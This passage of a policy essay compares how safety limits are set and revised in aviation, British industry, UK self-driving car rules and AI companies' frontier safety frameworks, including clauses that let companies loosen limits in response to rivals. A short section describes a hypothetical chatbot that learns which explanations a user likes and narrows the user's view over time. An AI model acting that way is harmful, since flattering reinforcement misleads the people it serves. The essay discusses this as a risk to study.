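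Averaging keeps the city from overreacting to a brief scare, but it also slows the response to a real warning. Tolerance halves after the accident, but the average falls by less than 3%, so the cap remains more than 50% above what residents would now accept. If the accident had exposed a serious fault, this adjustment would be much too slow.

The fixed cap does not change after the accident, or when evidence shows that cars are safer than assumed. Suppose crash data from the quiet years proved that each car was 20% less dangerous than the city had assumed. The city could then have raised the cap to 1.25 without increasing total risk, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The evidence would justify the rise in tolerance up to 1.25, but the rise from 1.25 to 1.61 would need some other reason, such as a greater benefit.

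A fixed limit does less damage if it caps harm rather than the activity that causes it. If a city capped expected injuries instead of the number of cars, safer cars would allow a larger fleet without any change to the rule. Capability thresholds for AI resemble a cap on cars, because they restrict what a system can do before extra safeguards apply. They may need to be revised more often than limits on harm, as developers learn which abilities are dangerous and which safeguards work.

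### Harms that build up without an accident

A limit that tightens only after accidents cannot control harms that occur without one. Li and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, breaks no rule, and would not count as an incident on its own. Over many conversations, though, the chatbot may learn which explanations the user likes and make it harder for the user to consider others.

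Li and colleagues argue that safety work neglects such harms in favor of vivid catastrophes and identifiable failures. They offer the example as a possibility to investigate and note that some people feel less lonely after using an AI companion.

If a chatbot did cause gradual harm, a tracking threshold could make it worse. In the robotaxi example, tolerance would reach 2.59 after ten years without an accident. An anchored threshold would stay the same, but it would not help much if regulators checked only individual replies or reviewed the limit only after an incident. They would have to choose a harm in advance, such as growing isolation, and measure it over time. A company could turn on a chatbot's memory for a random half of willing users and compare the two groups after six months. It would also need to look for people who fared much worse than average, because an average that shows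 no harm can hide them.

### Fixed limits with scheduled reviews

A compromise is for regulators to fix a limit for several years, then revise it at a set time using evidence and public deliberation. Much of the method could come from Fischhoff's proposal, in which panels of ordinary citizens, working more like juries than survey respondents, would decide what trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable in general. Experts would then check whether each technology meets that standard. This would leave questions of value to the public while preventing a sudden scare from changing the rules overnight.

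Regulators cannot wait for complete evidence before allowing a launch. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, self-driving cars would have to cover 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to prove with 99% confidence that they are safer than human drivers. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose letting a company launch with less certainty if it has done a practicable amount of testing, has sound engineering and a strong safety culture, and accepts stricter monitoring on the road. That monitoring would also provide evidence for the next review.

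A city could combine these ideas as follows:

1. A citizens' panel hears from experts, companies and people exposed to the risk, and recommends how much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits.
2. Elected officials adopt a limit and publish what evidence would justify loosening or tightening it.
3. Companies that make a reasonable case for safety may start, and they report crashes and near misses to the regulator.
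4. After three years, a new panel reviews the evidence and decides whether its members' values differ from those of the first.

The regulator would still need the power to stop a technology after a serious accident, but a pause need not change the limit. To ground the 737 MAX, regulators only had to decide that the plane might not be safe enough, not that the public now wanted safer planes in general. Any pause should expire unless the regulator gives new reasons for it, since otherwise it could become a permanent ban that no panel had approved.

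Both sides could fairly object. A panel of 50 people is not the public, and residents who were not on it may feel no more consulted than before. Companies would know when to lobby, and an accident the week before a review could sway the panel as strongly as a poll. AI can also change a lot in three years, so a limit for advanced models would need earlier reviews whenever tests revealed an important new ability.

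Regulators would also have to decide whether to demand stronger evidence for loosening a limit than for tightening it. That makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, as with an AI system that could help someone build a biological weapon. The case is weaker for robotaxis, because people can die when a city keeps out safe cars as well as when it admits dangerous ones.

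## How existing safety rules set and revise their thresholds

Most working safety systems combine fixed limits with requirements that change over time. Aviation regulators have kept the same numerical limit since the 1970s but have repeatedly changed what manufacturers must do to meet it. Britain's industrial regulator combines fixed outer limits with a duty that becomes stricter as safety equipment gets cheaper. AI companies mostly write their own limits and can rewrite them, which makes it easiest for a limit to loosen unnoticed.

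| | Limit | Who set it | What changes it | Role of public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, for each type of failure | British regulators, later copied by American and European ones | Nothing so far; accidents change the design rules instead | Indirect, through legislatures |
| British industry | A yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public | The Health and Safety Executive | New knowledge, better technology, public concern | Formal, through consultation and "societal concerns" |
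| Self-driving cars in Britain | As safe as a careful and competent human driver | Parliament and the transport secretary | New policy, or a change in how people drive | Consultations and workshops |
| Advanced AI models | Mostly abilities that trigger extra safeguards | Each company | The company's own revisions, sometimes after a rival's release | Almost none |

### One failure in a billion flight hours

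American rules for airliners require any system failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets the limit for each such failure at an average of one per billion flight hours.

The figure goes back to the design of Concorde in the 1960s and the British rules that followed. British regulators reasoned in three steps:

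1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, so all such faults together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
3. An airliner had at most about 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, so each could have a hundredth of that allowance.

In symbols:

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

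All three inputs were rough. If an airliner had 300 such failures, each right at the limit, the combined risk would be three times what the regulators intended. Much like Starr's method, the calculation started from the accident rate passengers already faced, and nobody asked them how much risk they would accept.

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. It has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have remained acceptably safe, and it stresses that the numbers are not targets for the accident rate. The limit therefore doesn't tighten automatically as flying gets safer. If severe accidents now happened once per 10 million hours, the same three steps would give a limit of one per 10 billion hours.

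Manufacturers cannot verify by flying that a plane meets the limit, because a fleet of 4,800 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 69 years to reach a billion hours. They have to rely on analysis instead, and a fixed limit gives no protection if the analysis rests on a false assumption, such as the one about pilots' reactions in the Boeing 737 MAX. After the MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failures and of how quickly pilots respond to them. The FAA changed its guidance accordingly but kept the same limit.

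The guidance also limits how far manufacturers can rely on calculated probabilities. A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated risk below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Accidents mostly change the rules about design and maintenance. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule issued that August, limits the risk that two failures will combine to cause a catastrophe when either could go undetected for more than one flight. It also requires manufacturers to include in a plane's mandatory maintenance the inspections that their safety analysis depends on. The rule addresses four NTSB recommendations from three prominent accident investigations, according to Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024).

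Two of those recommendations date from 1999. They followed the 1994 crash of a Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh, which killed all 132 people on board. The rudder had probably moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. The FAA ordered new rudder controls for existing 737s in 2002, but took 25 years to act on the recommendations in its general rules for new designs. An expert group had recommended consistent requirements in 2010, and European regulators had adopted them in 2020. Rules made this slowly are unlikely to reflect panic, but the delay is safe only because the FAA can also ground planes and order repairs within days.

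### Outer limits and the duty between them

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks of death into three regions:

- Above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual cases.
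- Below 1 in a million a year, it is broadly acceptable, and HSE usually asks for nothing more unless a further precaution is reasonably practicable.
- In between, it is tolerable only if the people responsible have made it as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE still presents this as the approach its inspectors use. The duty in the middle region has traditionally meant that a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As a rough formula, the company must pay if

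cost < *D* × deaths prevented × value of preventing a death

where *D* is greater than 1, to favor safety.

Suppose a guard rail would cut the yearly risk of death for 200 workers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.2 deaths, a benefit worth £200,000 at HSE's value of about £1 million per death prevented. If *D* is 3, the company must install the rail at any price below £600,000. If the price falls from £700,000 to £500,000, the rail becomes compulsory, even though nobody's opinion has changed and the outer limits are the same. Workers who have grown used to a danger are still entitled to the rail, so the duty works against habituation.

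HSE admits that the outer limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the yearly risk of death was 1 in 388,565 in services and 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing). Even the higher figure is about a thirteenth of the upper limit for workers. A few people may face a much higher risk than these averages show, but for most workers the duty to reduce risk matters more than the limit.

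Regulators consider public feeling under the heading of "societal concerns", which can outweigh the estimated risk. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. Such activities had a low death rate, and licensing was normally reserved for hazards such as explosives, nuclear plants and asbestos. The government still proposed licensing adventure centres, the public supported this in a consultation, and the rules took effect in 1996. HSE explains that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that look after young people.

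The three-year gap makes it less likely that the licensing was only a reaction to the first headlines. But people choose whether to answer a consultation, and those who are still upset have the most reason to. HSE has no fixed scale for deciding how much regulation a given level of concern justifies. In *Gauging Societal Concerns*, Mansfield (2003) lists choice, dread, mistrust and moral outrage among the things that affect what people will tolerate, and asks how anyone could measure them.

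HSE based its limit for large industrial accidents on a political judgment about one place. Parliament discussed the danger from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. HSE therefore treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single site is above once in 5,000 years. HSE warns that this figure may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

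The government is now revising this system. Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* attributes some of the nuclear industry's high costs and delays to risk aversion. His taskforce wants the government, rather than individual regulators, to define a national standard for tolerable risk (Nuclear Engineering International). It also wants to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of proportion (Burges Salmon, *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*). The government is adopting all the recommendations and expects to finish by the end of 2027 (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*).

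If "proportionate" came to mean that *D* is 1, the company in the example would have to install the guard rail only if it cost less than £200,000, rather than £600,000. The upper limit would still be 1 in 1,000. A government can therefore loosen a safety system considerably without changing its best-known number. Unlike drift, this change is at least public, with published reasons.

### A limit defined by human drivers

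Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The Department for Transport published draft principles in *Automated vehicles* in June 2026. The consultation on them closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

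The draft sets the standard at the minimum the Act allows, a level of safety equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers. Its ten principles mostly describe behavior, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and driving predictably. Under the draft, vehicles should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, which would rule out saving passengers by putting cyclists at greater risk.

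The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target for self-driving cars, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce reliable statistics, police records of crashes are incomplete, and collision figures arrive only after the government has authorised a vehicle. The decision avoids false precision but leaves more to assessors' judgment. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues note in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* that "careful and competent" still has no clear definition.

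The public had more influence here than on the aviation limit. When an earlier government consulted on the standard, 56% of respondents favored it and 39% opposed it. The Department then commissioned six workshops where members of the public learned about the subject before giving their views, much like Fischhoff's citizens' panel. Participants supported the standard moderately, and more strongly once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver. Other research for the consultation suggested that a stricter standard could significantly increase public support. The government still chose the less strict standard because it expected a stricter one to delay the cars and their benefits.

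A limit defined relative to human drivers can change when people drive differently. The crash rates in the table are invented, with careful drivers' current rate set to 1.

| | Careful drivers | Other drivers | Share of miles by other drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 6 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Fewer drunk or distracted drivers | 1 | 6 | 5% | 1.25 |
| Automatic braking halves all crashes | 0.5 | 3 | 20% | 1.0 |

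A self-driving car with a crash rate of 1.5 is safer than the average driver now, but it would not be if the police caught more drunk drivers or if better brakes made all drivers safer. A car with a rate of 0.9 meets the careful-driver standard now and would still meet it if the police caught more drunk drivers, but not if better brakes made careful drivers safer. Under the draft principles, self-driving cars would be compared with drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so other people's drunk driving would not make the standard easier for carmakers to meet.

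These movements could be large. The government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads by 65% by 2035. If average human drivers improved by that much, a car twice as safe as today's average driver would be more dangerous than the average driver of 2035. Standards could also fall, for instance if people lost driving skill because their cars did most of the driving. The draft's focus on behavior should slow any movement, since assessors' idea of careful driving probably changes more slowly than crash rates.

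American regulators of self-driving cars have relied more on permits and recalls. California suspended Cruise's permits after the pedestrian crash in San Francisco, and Waymo recalled its software after its cars passed stopped school buses. Permits and recalls let officials respond to specific evidence within weeks. But without a published limit, it is hard to tell whether officials are becoming more lenient as the cars become familiar, or stricter after a scare.

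### Limits that AI companies write for themselves

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish their capability thresholds in safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that most of this risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to make parts of it compulsory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores assess companies' written commitments rather than their practices, and SaferAI had helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework.

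Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to tolerate. Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on research and industry forums rather than asking the public.

No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company gave an acceptable probability of such harm, whereas aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophe to one in a billion.

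Three of the largest developers have had clauses that let them accept more risk in response to what competitors do. The table covers specific versions because companies revise these documents often.

| Framework | What could loosen the limit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
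| Anthropic, before version 3 | A rival has dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic's own model would add little risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate it |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A model adds only a small risk compared with competitors' models | No stated method for weighing safety against innovation |

Companies have also weakened their frameworks through ordinary editing. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" show them fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind once cited a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 of its framework refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, which allows a looser reading later without another edit. Version 3 of Anthropic's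 framework dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if necessary, but Anthropic explained its reasons at length, so outsiders could at least dispute them.

Governments have begun to regulate how AI companies set risk limits, but not yet what those limits should be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks them to define in advance what risk they will accept, using measurable tiers of model capability and a safety margin, and not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. They must also log changes to their frameworks, with reasons. But each company proposes its own criteria and has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

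California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish a framework and explain important changes to it. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. The fines should make companies follow their frameworks, but they also give companies a reason to commit to less in them.

### How marginal comparisons let the total rise

Marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds, is a sensible measure for a company that wants to know what difference its own release would make. But it has two weaknesses as a limit.

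Small additions can build up. Suppose that each new model may add at most a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, that the risks are independent, and that old models stay available. After *n* releases,

total yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

If 12 companies each release four models, *n* is 48 and the total is about 4.7%, even though every company obeyed the limit.

Marginal comparisons can also lead every company to leave out the same risk. Suppose two companies offer models that could help someone build a weapon, and an attacker needs only one. If either company withdrew its model, the attacker would use the other, so each can correctly say that its own model adds no risk. Yet withdrawing both would remove the danger. While both models are available, a third company could release a similar one and make the same argument.

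According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum makes the industry's counterargument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals keep weaker safeguards. One company therefore cannot solve the problem alone.

Concorde's regulators worked in the opposite direction: they set a total acceptable risk for all system failures and divided it among 100 possible failures. A government could do the same for AI. If it would accept a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from all advanced models together, and expected 50 of them, it could allow each one a 1-in-50,000 chance. Nobody can yet estimate such small probabilities for AI models with any confidence, so regulators would have to begin with cruder substitutes, such as a required level of security for every model with a given ability. A common requirement would still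 prevent companies from using each other's models to excuse the risks of their own.

### Protection against drift and against panic

The strongest protection against drift is an absolute limit controlled by someone other than the company it restrains. Boeing, for example, cannot respond to a rival's riskier plane by raising the one-in-a-billion limit. The British duty to reduce risk keeps pressure on companies to improve safety even when they are well within the limit. Neither the limit nor the duty helps much if a company's analysis is wrong, so regulators also need independent checks of its assumptions. Change logs are a weaker safeguard because they expose drift without preventing it.

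Regulators can guard against panic by separating emergency action from the long-term rule, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Britain consulted before it licensed adventure centres, but consultation only slows a reaction, and regulators who weigh what HSE calls "societal concerns" could still act on a fear that has little basis.

Aviation offers the best evidence that safety limits work, since deaths fell for decades while the limit stayed the same. But engines, training and air traffic control also improved, so the fall is evidence that the whole system worked, rather than the limit itself. Risks in British workplaces were far below HSE's upper limits by 2000, though a shift towards safer kinds of work may explain some of that. Britain's standard for self-driving cars is still untested because no company runs them there at scale.

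There is a little evidence for AI frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted on a test result rather than waiting for an attack, which is how capability thresholds should work. A harder test would be whether a company keeps an expensive safeguard, or holds a model back, when a rival has released a similar model without one.
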